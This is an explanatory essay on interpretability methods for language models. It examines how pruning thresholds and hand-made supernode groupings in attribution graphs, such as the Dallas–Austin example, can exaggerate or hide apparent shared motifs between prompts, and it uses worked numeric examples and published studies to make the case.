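# How manual supernode grouping and pruning thresholds can make attribution graphs look alike

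## Attribution graphs and what it means for two of them to share a motif

An attribution graph maps how a language model computed one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are small units of the model's internal activity that a person can name, and its edges record how strongly each unit affected later ones. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed the method's current form in March 2025, and several other groups have since built open tools for it. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its parts.

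An attribution graph covers one prompt, so saying something general about a model requires comparing several graphs and looking for a recurring pattern, or motif. Raw graphs are far too big to compare directly, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An analyst therefore prunes each graph, groups the remaining nodes, names the groups, and draws a small diagram to compare with the others. Each step discards detail, and some of that detail may be what made the graphs different. It is hard to tell how much of the resemblance was originally in the model without knowing what these steps do.

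### Features, transcoders and edges

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers that a stack of layers updates. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use artificial neurons to process each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to these numbers, and the running total, called the residual stream, is what later layers take as input.

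Neurons make poor units of explanation because most of them respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a transcoder to stand in for the MLP layers and studying the transcoder instead. Its units, called features, stay at zero on most text. Each becomes active on a recognisable pattern, such as the word "Dallas", the state of Texas, or a place in a sentence where a capital city should come next. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the output of the real MLP layers and penalises it for using many features at once. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about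 235 were active on an average token.

The match is imperfect; for that transcoder the normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. To study a given prompt, the method therefore adds an error term at each point, equal to whatever the features failed to reconstruct. It also copies the attention patterns (how much each position drew on each earlier one) from the model's real run and holds them fixed, and does the same with the model's normalisation factors. After these repairs the substitute gives exactly the model's output on that one prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then a simple product:

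`edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight(s → t)`

The weight is the sum over every linear path from the output of s to the input of t. Some paths go directly through the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer that move information between positions. With invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has activation 5 and its weight into a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, the edge is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The edges into a feature together account for its input before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active.

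The same two features can have a strong edge in one prompt's graph and a weak one in another's, even though the model has not changed. The activation of the source feature s varies with the prompt. So does part of the weight, because the routes through attention depend on where the heads attended. Only the direct route, which bypasses attention, stays the same across prompts.

The full graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error terms and the candidate next tokens. Each edge is a direct effect. Pruning relies on influence, which is a node's total effect on the output over all paths, ignoring sign.

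### From the Dallas prompt to the Dallas diagram

Give a capable model the words "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and it continues with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised some similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this prompt, with "Fact:" in front, as their introductory example for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The core of their diagram looks like this:

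```
Dallas  ──►  Texas  ─────────┐
                             ├──►  say Austin  ──►  "Austin"
capital ──►  say a capital ──┘
```

Each label other than the quoted output stands for a supernode, a group of features treated as one unit. A label that begins with "say" marks features best understood by the token they promote. The graph behind the diagram also has shortcuts, including direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features that skip Texas. So the graph contains both the two-step route and something like the memorised answer.

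Producing such a picture from the model takes six steps, and the analyst makes choices at every one. First, software computes the graph, using the prompt, the set of features and the output token to trace back from that the analyst has picked. Second, the analyst sets a pruning threshold, which is the share of total influence that the remaining nodes must account for, and an algorithm decides which nodes to keep. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the rest of the work is mostly done by hand. Third, the analyst reads examples of the text that activates the nodes and selects those that look important. Fourth, the analyst groups these nodes into supernodes by whatever shared trait matters to the claim at issue. Fifth, the analyst labels each group. Last, the analyst draws the diagram and decides which arrows to include.

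Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the whole procedure, and repeated the Dallas study on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The web link to their Dallas graph stores the analyst's settings. The pruning threshold is 0.6, while the default in the *circuit-tracer* documentation is 0.8. The analyst selected 26 nodes and placed 19 of them in five supernodes. The "Texas" supernode contains six features, all at the token "Dallas", from layers 4 to 20. One of these features is also active at the next token, "is", and the analyst selected that node but left it out of the "Texas" supernode. These choices are reasonable, but another careful analyst could have made different ones and produced a different diagram.

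Lindsey and colleagues, who helped develop the method, describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues, who also helped develop it, deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics, and they do not measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining parts explain. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a full manual annotation takes one to two researcher-hours. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that take images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

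Published graphs may also look more alike than graphs in general because they tend to be the ones that were easier to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from those successes. Prompts whose graphs were hard to interpret are mostly missing from the literature.

### Three meanings of "the same motif"

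*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several laboratories, calls a single graph an "execution trace". Such a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds in general. Motifs are appealing because one that turns up on many prompts begins to look like an algorithm. Hanna and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to combine the circuits of many inputs into one account of a task. In the meantime, researchers compare graphs, and these comparisons can support claims of very different strength.

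Lindsey and colleagues' second prompt replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland". They called the diagram they drew for it "analogous" to the first, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". What exactly do the two graphs share?

In the strictest sense, two graphs share a motif if they contain the same features joined by the same edges. This claim of identity is the easiest to check. Every feature has a fixed number in its transcoder, so a program can list the features in each graph, count the ones that appear in both and compare the edges between them, without anyone reading a label. The count needs a baseline, because any two English sentences will share some features, and two that both start with "Fact: the capital of the state containing" will share many. The Dallas and Oakland graphs could pass this test only in part, because their "capital" features may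 well be the same but their Texas and California features are not. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) applies a version of this idea, using the word "scaffold" for features that appear in two graphs and fall into the same supernode in both. That is close to identity, though it already depends on how a person or program grouped the features.

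Requiring two graphs to contain the same features would be too strict as the only test of a shared motif. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Transcoders tend to learn many narrow features where a person would expect one broad one, a problem known as feature splitting, so a single mechanism can run through different features on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly treat the amount of generalisation they can detect as "only a lower bound". Supernodes are useful because real similarities would be missed without some grouping.

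A looser claim is that different features play the same causal role, as when a California feature links Oakland to Sacramento in one graph and a Texas feature links Dallas to Austin in another. I think most people mean this when they say two circuits are analogous, and it is the most interesting of the three claims.

The two graphs alone cannot establish that the model uses the same mechanism on both prompts. Their edges describe the replacement model, not the real one, and an analyst paired "Texas" with "California" by reading labels. The evidence has to come from intervening on the real model. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues produced the same change of answer in Gemma-2-2B.

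The swap is good evidence that the two groups can play the same role. But it doesn't test the rest of the diagram, because it would still work if the model got from Dallas to Texas and from Oakland to California by quite different routes. Showing that the whole motif recurs requires testing each of its arrows on each prompt.

The loosest claim is that the boxes and arrows in two graphs form the same pattern, whatever the boxes contain. One example that Lindsey and colleagues point to is the coherent feedforward loop, a term from the biologist Uri Alon's taxonomy of circuits in living cells. In such a loop, A promotes C directly and also promotes B, which promotes C. "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" form one because "Dallas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

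Here the evidence has to be statistical, because feedforward loops are very hard to avoid. Influence in an attribution graph runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph has no cycles, and any three nodes that are all linked to one another must form a feedforward loop. The signs of the edges determine whether the loop is coherent. Edges can also skip layers, which makes linked triples common. Finding the loop in both a graph about state capitals and a graph about rhyme is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism. The loop would have to be more frequent than in randomly rewired graphs with the same general structure, and even then the finding might be about transformers in general rather than the two prompts. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael Kenney that applies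 this kind of analysis to attribution graphs.

If two motifs are identical, they are also the same in the other two senses, at least inside the substitute model. The reverse doesn't follow, but readers can easily assume it does because published diagrams show the shape and labels of a graph without showing the features inside each box. When two diagrams match, the reader has evidence that the shapes match but must rely on the analyst's judgment that the boxes correspond.

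### What is missing before anyone prunes

Attribution graphs omit some differences between two prompts. The largest omission comes from holding attention fixed. The graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they attended to one position rather than another.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which everything of interest falls in this gap. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. In the graph, features on the "B" token in the list of options feed the output "B", partly through a "say B" feature. The graph does not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

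Suppose the next question is about chemistry and the right answer is again B. Its graph would very likely have the same centre: the "B" token, "say B", "B". The graph of a model that knew no history or chemistry and simply favoured the middle option would too. These graphs would match in shape and role, and perhaps in identity, since the features for the letter B could be the same ones. The match would be real, but it would give no evidence about how the model chooses answers, because the choice happened in the attention patterns, which the method took as given.

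In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later filled in the missing part by breaking each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. On the World War II question, the heads that fetched the "B" attended to "correct answer" features on the right option, and steering those features changed the model's answer.

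The same work reports a near-match in a real model. The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced back from each answer and reached a "plausible properties of things" feature for yellow and a "discordant statements" feature for red. Both took strong input from features on the word "banana", many of them generic noun features. These inputs varied somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. The difference was explained by the attention heads carrying the edges, with one set of heads for yellow and another for red. An ordinary attribution graph hides this distinction because it adds all the heads together into one edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which a single edge combines more than forty heads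 in the ordinary model, compared with five in a version trained to use attention sparingly.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a sparse, more readable replacement for attention layers. Since April 2026, the public platform Neuronpedia has been able to generate graphs with attention nodes of this type for the model Qwen3-1.7B. Lin and colleagues illustrate these graphs with the Dallas prompt. Older graphs lack these nodes, and careful pruning and grouping can't make up for that when the graphs are compared.

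Attribution graphs also omit the computations behind their error terms, though they show the error terms themselves as nodes. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and it has no interpretation, so any path traced back to it ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal. Two graphs can show all the same features even when the influence passing through their error nodes comes from unrelated computations.

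Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity is sometimes the reason for the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them, and a familiar name does. The suppressed features therefore don't appear in a graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at every feature active in at least one of the two. The mechanism showed up as a difference between the prompts, and neither the analyst nor the software could have found it from the Jordan graph alone.

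## Pruning thresholds and the nodes that survive them

Pruning is the first step that removes content from the attribution graph. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, roughly one node in ten and one edge in five hundred remain, and analysts group, label and compare only those. Because pruning removes the weakest nodes first, if two prompts share their strongest features and differ in their weak ones, their pruned graphs will look more alike than their full graphs did.

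### How the algorithm ranks and cuts

The algorithm works on one graph at a time, in six steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, so that −2 becomes 2.
2. Divide each edge into a node by the sum of all the edges into that node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. The results form a matrix A. Its entry for a target t and a source s is the share of t's direct input that comes from s.
3. Add up the paths of every length. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it. A holds the paths of one edge, A² those of two edges, and so on. With I as the identity matrix, the sum is `B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I`.
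4. Read each node's influence on the output from B. If the graph traces several candidate next tokens, average over them, giving each token a weight equal to its probability.
5. Sort the nodes from most to least influential, and keep them for as long as their running total is at most 80% of all influence.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the nodes that remain. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the strongest edges up to 98% of the total.

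The sum in step 3 is finite because the graph has no cycles, so no path can go on for ever.

A small piece of the Dallas graph, with invented numbers, shows what the scores mean. Suppose the output "Austin" receives 6 from "say Austin" and 2 from "Texas", while "say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas" and 2 from "say a capital". The shares are 0.75 and 0.25 for the output, and 0.6 and 0.4 for "say Austin". The influence of "say Austin" is therefore 0.75. "Texas" reaches the output both directly and through "say Austin", so its influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. "Say a capital" reaches it only through "say Austin", so its influence is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30.

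These scores add up to 1.75 because a path adds to the score of every node it passes through. The default setting's 80% is a share of that total, not 80% of the reasons for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues use the latter reading only "very roughly speaking". The difference matters most when a graph contains chains of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. Each feature in such a chain collects influence, so a long chain takes up more of the total and can push unrelated nodes below the cut.

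Ranking nodes by influence has good support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than would be expected of a ranking that used no information about the graph. The choice of where to cut the ranking has no such support. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths in a graph that a person could still read.

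The ranking of nodes also becomes less reliable as their influence weakens. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They removed single features from the real model and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The predictions held up well for the strongest pairs. Among pairs with low or middling predicted influence, two pairs with similar predictions could differ tenfold or more in their real effect. A pruning threshold usually separates weak nodes from slightly weaker ones, where a small difference in score may mean little.

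### What a stricter threshold removes

Ameisen and colleagues published the same graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that still has a visible source in the graph, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. Input from error terms and removed nodes counts as missing. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the input tokens to the output entirely through surviving nodes.

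Removing the first nodes lowers completeness very little. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, whereas lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12. The 27 nodes left at 0.7 hold on average about 2.6% of the total influence each, compared with about 0.05% each for the 99 nodes between 0.9 and 0.95.

Most of the nodes are therefore in the part of the graph that matters least. Pruning them makes sense when the goal is to understand this one prompt. But comparing two prompts by counting the nodes they share requires caution, because the count depends mainly on how many of these less important nodes the threshold keeps. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to the default of 0.8 removes 181 of this graph's 236 nodes.

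### How a cut can create an overlap

An invented example makes the effect easy to follow. Two prompts each have a graph with eight features. Three features in the first graph play the same roles as three in the second. They carry 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 of the influence in the first graph and 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20 in the second, which makes 0.80 in both. The other five features in each graph carry 0.04 each and have no counterpart. Jaccard overlap, the number of roles in both graphs divided by the number in either, then depends on the threshold as follows:

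| Node threshold | Features left per graph | Roles in both / roles in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 8 | 3/13 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 3/9 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.95, each graph keeps three of its unmatched features, which brings the running total to 0.92. A fourth would bring it to 0.96, above the threshold. At 0.8, pruning removes all the unmatched features and the two graphs have exactly the same roles, although the model and prompts have not changed.

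The perfect match is partly right, because the shared roles do carry four-fifths of the influence on both prompts. But the two pruned diagrams aren't evidence that the prompts have the same circuit, because pruning removed every feature that could have shown a difference. Weighting the overlap by influence reduces the problem. If each role counts by the smaller of its two influences in the numerator and the larger in the denominator, the overlap is 0.60 without pruning, 0.69 at 0.95 and 0.88 at 0.8, which is a much less steep rise than in the unweighted overlap.

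The example also assumes that the matching features are the strong ones. If the strong features were specific to each prompt and the weak ones were shared, pruning would make two similar graphs look unrelated. Experiments would have to show which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could vary between pairs of prompts.

For the Dallas and Oakland prompts, Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, found 148 features in both graphs, 55 only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. Dividing the influence they report for each group by its count gives an average of about 0.43% per shared feature, 0.39% per Dallas-only feature and 0.31% per Oakland-only feature. The shared features are stronger on average, as in the invented example, but not by much, so a moderately stricter threshold would probably raise this pair's overlap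 only a little. However, these averages come from graphs that had already been pruned, so they don't cover the low-influence nodes that pruning removed.

### Signs, uneven detail and false differences

Because the first step of the algorithm takes absolute values, a node that pushes the answer down can rank as high as one that pushes it up. In the small Dallas example, suppose the direct edge from "Texas" to "Austin" were −2 instead of 2. The score of "Texas" would still be 0.70, even though its direct effect of −0.25 would cancel more than half of the 0.45 it contributes through "say Austin". Pruning could therefore keep a feature at the same rank on two prompts even if the feature drives the answer on one and does very little on the other.

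Real graphs contain edges of both signs. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features had positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football". An analyst can look up the original sign of any edge that survives, but a comparison that only counts surviving nodes doesn't use it. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero. Inhibition then has no effect on the ranking, so a node that matters only because it suppresses something will drop out.

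Mazur and colleagues had the opposite problem. An image has about a thousand positions in their model, so before pruning they merge all copies of a feature into one node and sum their signed effects. A feature that helps at one position and hurts at another ends up with a small total, so pruning may remove it. They say this can hide structure, but they don't think it was the main limitation in the cases they studied.

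Two graphs pruned at the same threshold can differ in their level of detail. FLUX.1 processes text and images in separate streams, and Mazur and colleagues traced graphs back from individual features in each. After pruning at 80%, graphs for image features had a median of 310 nodes and graphs for text features a median of 493, even though the text graphs were much smaller before pruning. Mazur and colleagues attribute this to influence being concentrated in a few very strong features in the image stream but spread more evenly in the text stream, so that it takes more text features to reach 80%.

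Two diagrams with the same threshold in the caption could also differ almost twofold in how much they explain. Mazur and colleagues exempt error nodes from pruning, so their 80% threshold applies only to the influence of features and inputs. In their pruned graphs, features accounted on average for 84% of what the method set out to explain for text targets and 46% for image targets.

The size of the graph before pruning also affects how many nodes remain. Mazur and colleagues limit how many features the software traces back from. When they raised this limit from 500 to 1,500 on a set of 30 targets, the average pruned graph grew from 317 nodes to 652 at the same thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues use a similar shortcut for long prompts, tracing only the most influential nodes and counting the rest as error. Graphs for long and short prompts may therefore have been pruned by different amounts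 before anyone sets a threshold.

A pruning threshold can also create a false difference between graphs. If the strongest feature in the second invented graph carried 0.36 instead of 0.35, and the unmatched features shrank slightly to compensate, the three matching features would add up to 0.81. The published pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at most 0.8, so it would drop the third feature from the second graph, where its influence is 0.20, but keep its counterpart in the first, where the influence is only 0.15. The overlap would fall from 3/3 to 2/3, and the second prompt would appear to lack a step that is actually stronger there. Mazur and colleagues keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches at least 80%, a rule that would keep all three features in both graphs. Their rule also has borderline cases, at slightly different numbers.

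Work by Patel and colleagues contains a possible real case. They built 100 prompts like the Dallas one, each of which requires the model to identify a state or country before naming its capital, and heavily pruned the resulting graphs. At least one feature for the state or country survived in 99 of the graphs, and none survived in the other. The model may have answered that prompt without the intermediate step, or the features for the step may have been slightly too weak to pass the threshold. The pruned graph looks the same in both cases, and only a looser threshold could distinguish them.

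### The thresholds that published work uses

Hanna and colleagues made the values of Ameisen and colleagues the defaults in *circuit-tracer*, which has probably done more than any argument to make 0.8 the usual choice. Other published work departs from it in both directions:

| Work | Node threshold | Edge threshold | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.98 | 55 nodes for the acronym prompt |
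| Hanna and colleagues, defaults | 0.8 | 0.98 | Varies with the prompt |
| Mazur and colleagues | 0.8 in each stream | 0.98 in each stream | Medians of 310 and 493 nodes |
| Birardi and Paulo | 0.8, then 0.95 | 0.85 | 200 to 700 features |
| Patel and colleagues, comparison with human annotation | 0.7 | 0.98 | About 585 features |
| Patel and colleagues, capitals and Wikipedia prompts | 0.4 | 0.98 | About 40 to 80 nodes |

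The numbers in the threshold columns are hard to compare directly. Birardi and Paulo apply their 0.95 threshold to graphs that Neuronpedia has already pruned at 0.8. If the 0.95 applies to the influence left after that pruning, the two steps together keep about 76% of the original influence, which is stricter than the usual default even though 0.95 sounds far looser. Their edge threshold of 0.85 also removes many more weak edges than the usual 0.98 would. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could easily misjudge how much detail the graphs contain.

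Patel and colleagues use a different threshold in each of two separate experiments, so the change does not in itself distort either result. Their method uses a paid language model to read every feature, so the stricter threshold saves money. Annotating a graph costs about 60 cents at 0.7 and about 5 cents at 0.4. But anyone comparing graphs across the two experiments would find large differences in detail that are unrelated to the prompts.

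The same threshold can also leave graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues has 27 nodes, while the graphs of Patel and colleagues have around 585 features. The models, prompts and transcoders all differ, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes to the gap. Graph size can also vary widely for a single prompt. For the Dallas prompt, Patel and colleagues show a graph with 42 features at a threshold of 0.4, and Birardi and Paulo report 1,182 features at their own setting. Both teams used versions of Gemma-2-2B, though with different kinds of transcoder. A "Texas" group that is prominent among 42 features could be a minor detail among 1,182.

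### Sweeping the threshold

An analyst can test whether the conclusion depends on the pruning threshold by repeating the comparison at many thresholds. This means starting with both full graphs, pruning them at, say, 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 0.95, and calculating the overlap each time, including once with no pruning. The software prunes the graphs, so most of the effort goes into grouping the features. It is best to group them once, at the loosest practical threshold, and then let stricter thresholds remove members from the groups. If the analyst regrouped the features at every threshold, a change in overlap could come from the new groups instead of the pruning.

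The ranking of the nodes does not depend on the threshold, so every node that survives at 0.7 also survives at 0.9. A motif found at 0.7 therefore keeps all its nodes at every looser setting, and reporting that it "survived" there adds nothing. Its edges can change slightly, because the algorithm scores them again after removing nodes. The amount of unmatched material around the motif can also change. In the invented example, the three shared roles are present at every threshold from 0.8 upwards, while the overlap falls from 1.00 to 0.23.

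Tightening the threshold during the sweep tests whether the motif consists of the most influential nodes or depends on weak ones. The 99 graphs in which Patel and colleagues found a feature for the state or country at a threshold of 0.4 do well on this test, because that step remained after pruning removed most of each graph. Loosening the threshold tests whether the two graphs still resemble each other once the weaker features return. A resemblance that persists in both directions is not due to a lucky choice of threshold. It could still come from how the analyst grouped and labelled the features, and it could be just as strong between unrelated prompts, which only a comparison with control pairs can rule out.

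Comparing the two graphs at equal completeness is also fairer than comparing them at the same threshold. If one graph reaches a completeness of 0.7 with 55 nodes and the other needs 150, the comparison would use those sizes. Reporting the completeness of both graphs beside the overlap would take almost no effort, and readers could see when one graph explains much less than the other.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) ran a large, related sweep on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using attention heads, MLP layers and residual connections instead of transcoder features. For each of several thousand Wikipedia sentences, they started at the model's last token and repeatedly added the connection that made up the largest share of its target's input. They stopped at 26 sizes between 0.001% and 80% of the full graph.

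The layers represented in the subgraph changed with its size. Subgraphs with less than 0.01% of the connections consisted almost entirely of connections in the model's final layers. At about 0.1%, roughly the smallest size that could recover the model's most likely next token, 80% of the connections were in the early and early-middle layers. Beyond 1%, later layers and attention heads made up a growing share. Analysts who each looked at only one of these sizes could confidently reach quite different conclusions about where in the model the computation happens.

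In the same sweep, randomly chosen pairs of sentences had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5 in the components they used at the 0.1% size, well above the chance level Kervadec and colleagues calculated. In Qwen3-14B, the most common fifth of the components accounted for 80% of connections at that size, and this concentration weakened as the subgraphs grew. Small subgraphs consisted largely of parts that the model uses for almost any sentence. Features are far more numerous and more specialised than heads and layers, so unrelated prompts should share a smaller proportion of them. But if strict pruning of attribution graphs also tends to keep general-purpose parts, a high overlap between two heavily pruned graphs is weak evidence that the prompts have anything particular in common.

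## Grouping features into supernodes by hand

Unlike pruning, which removes features from a graph, grouping keeps them but hides the differences between them. Two graphs with no features in common can therefore end up with supernodes with the same labels.

Some grouping is sensible. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Showing them separately would add boxes to the diagram without explaining anything more.

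### The criteria and how analysts choose among them

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to input or output tokens, or have similar edges to other nodes in the graph. They choose the trait that "is important for the claim we are making about the mechanism". They also prefer the members of a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried some automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings that their claims needed.

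These criteria can conflict. Suppose the Dallas graph has a feature that is active on text about Texas and promotes the word "Austin". It belongs in "Texas" based on its contexts, but in "say Austin" based on its effect on the output. If the analyst puts it in "Texas", its edge to the output becomes a shortcut that skips "say Austin". If the analyst puts it in "say Austin", the same edge becomes the last step of the two-step route. Both choices follow the criteria but give different pictures of how the model reached its answer.

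Hanna and colleagues link to a hand-made Dallas annotation in which one group is labeled "capital cities / say a capital city". The label mixes two of these grounds, since its first half describes what the group's features respond to and its second half describes what they promote.

Choosing the grouping criterion based on the claim is reasonable when a diagram illustrates a mechanism that other evidence supports. It is riskier when the claim is that two prompts share a mechanism, because researchers then rely partly on that claim to decide which features count as the same.

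A supernode can also contain very different features. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found a complex set of mechanisms that seemed to supply information about Jordan, and put them all into one supernode. It includes features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things. One polysemantic feature is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues keep such features as long as one of their meanings matters on the prompt.

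That rule is fair for explaining one prompt, but it gives the analyst a lot of discretion when comparing two. Suppose the model recognises another athlete from a single full-name feature, with no contribution from features for the first name or for other celebrities. An analyst could still draw one box labelled with the athlete's name, and the two diagrams would match at that point even though the model recognised the two people differently.

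Ameisen and colleagues call grouping features by hand "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their groups are and leave readers to judge this from the interactive graphs. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping, points out that earlier grouping was entirely manual, so nobody had established what properties a good supernode has. It also reports that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. An analyst who grouped by inputs alone would put features that make the answer more likely in the same supernode as features that make it less likely.

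The analyst also decides which features to leave out of the groups, such as the "boring" but necessary ones that mark a prompt as mathematical. Two addition prompts probably share these features, so omitting them makes the graphs look less alike, whereas an addition prompt and a geography prompt would have different ones, so omitting them removes a difference. For future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more principled approach of ignoring the features present in every prompt in a family. This would at least treat all the graphs in the family the same way, and it would tend to make them look less alike.

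### How many edges become one arrow

After grouping, software combines the edges between the members of two groups into a single arrow. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues use this formula:

`arrow(S → T) = Σₜ [ frac_external(t) × Σₛ A′(t, s) ] / Σₜ frac_external(t)`

Here s runs over the members of S, and t over the members of T. A′(t, s) is the normalised edge from s to t, or the share of t's input that comes from s, and frac_external(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up what each target member receives from the source group, then averages over the target members. Members that get most of their input from inside their own group count for less in this average.

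It takes little to produce an arrow between two groups. In an invented example, the source group has four members and the target group has three, so there are twelve possible pairs.

| Edges from source members to target members | frac_external of the three target members | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| One pair has a share of 0.6, the other eleven have none | 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| All twelve pairs have a share of 0.05 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |
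| One pair has a share of 0.6, the other eleven have none | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |

The top two rows give the same arrow, although in one a single feature drives a single feature and in the other every source feature connects to every target feature. In the bottom row, two of the target members take 90% of their input from inside the group. They barely count in the average, so the one strong pair now produces an arrow of 0.5 between the whole groups. This may be reasonable if those two members only pass on what the third receives, but the diagram doesn't show that eleven of the twelve pairs have no edge.

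An arrow from the "Michael Jordan" supernode to the "basketball" supernode could come from the feature that recognises the full name, or from a polysemantic feature that an analyst included for completeness. If the arrow came from a different kind of feature in a second graph, the two diagrams would still match. Reporting how many feature pairs account for most of each arrow's weight would reveal this difference.

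Grouping also causes a problem when features have effects with opposite signs. Suppose one member of a source supernode contributes +0.3 to a target and another contributes −0.3. Adding the signed contributions gives 0 and the arrow disappears, while adding their absolute values gives 0.6. Neither total shows that the members have opposite effects, which is a good reason to group only features that affect later nodes in the same direction.

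The size of a group is also easy to miss. In the acronym study, the "say _A" supernode contains one feature and the "say D_" supernode contains six, but a simplified diagram shows one box for each.

### A chain and a fork with the same diagram

Grouping can also hide the order in which things happen. In the following invented graphs, the letters stand for features:

```
Chain:            a ──► b ──► c ──► output

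Fork:             a ──► b ──► output
                  a ──► c ──► output

b and c grouped:  a ──► [b, c] ──► output     (from either graph)
```

The mechanisms are different. In the chain, feature c depends entirely on b, so switching off b would cut the only route to the output. In the fork, switching off b would leave the route through c intact. An analyst might still group b with c in both graphs, for instance because both features respond to text about Texas.

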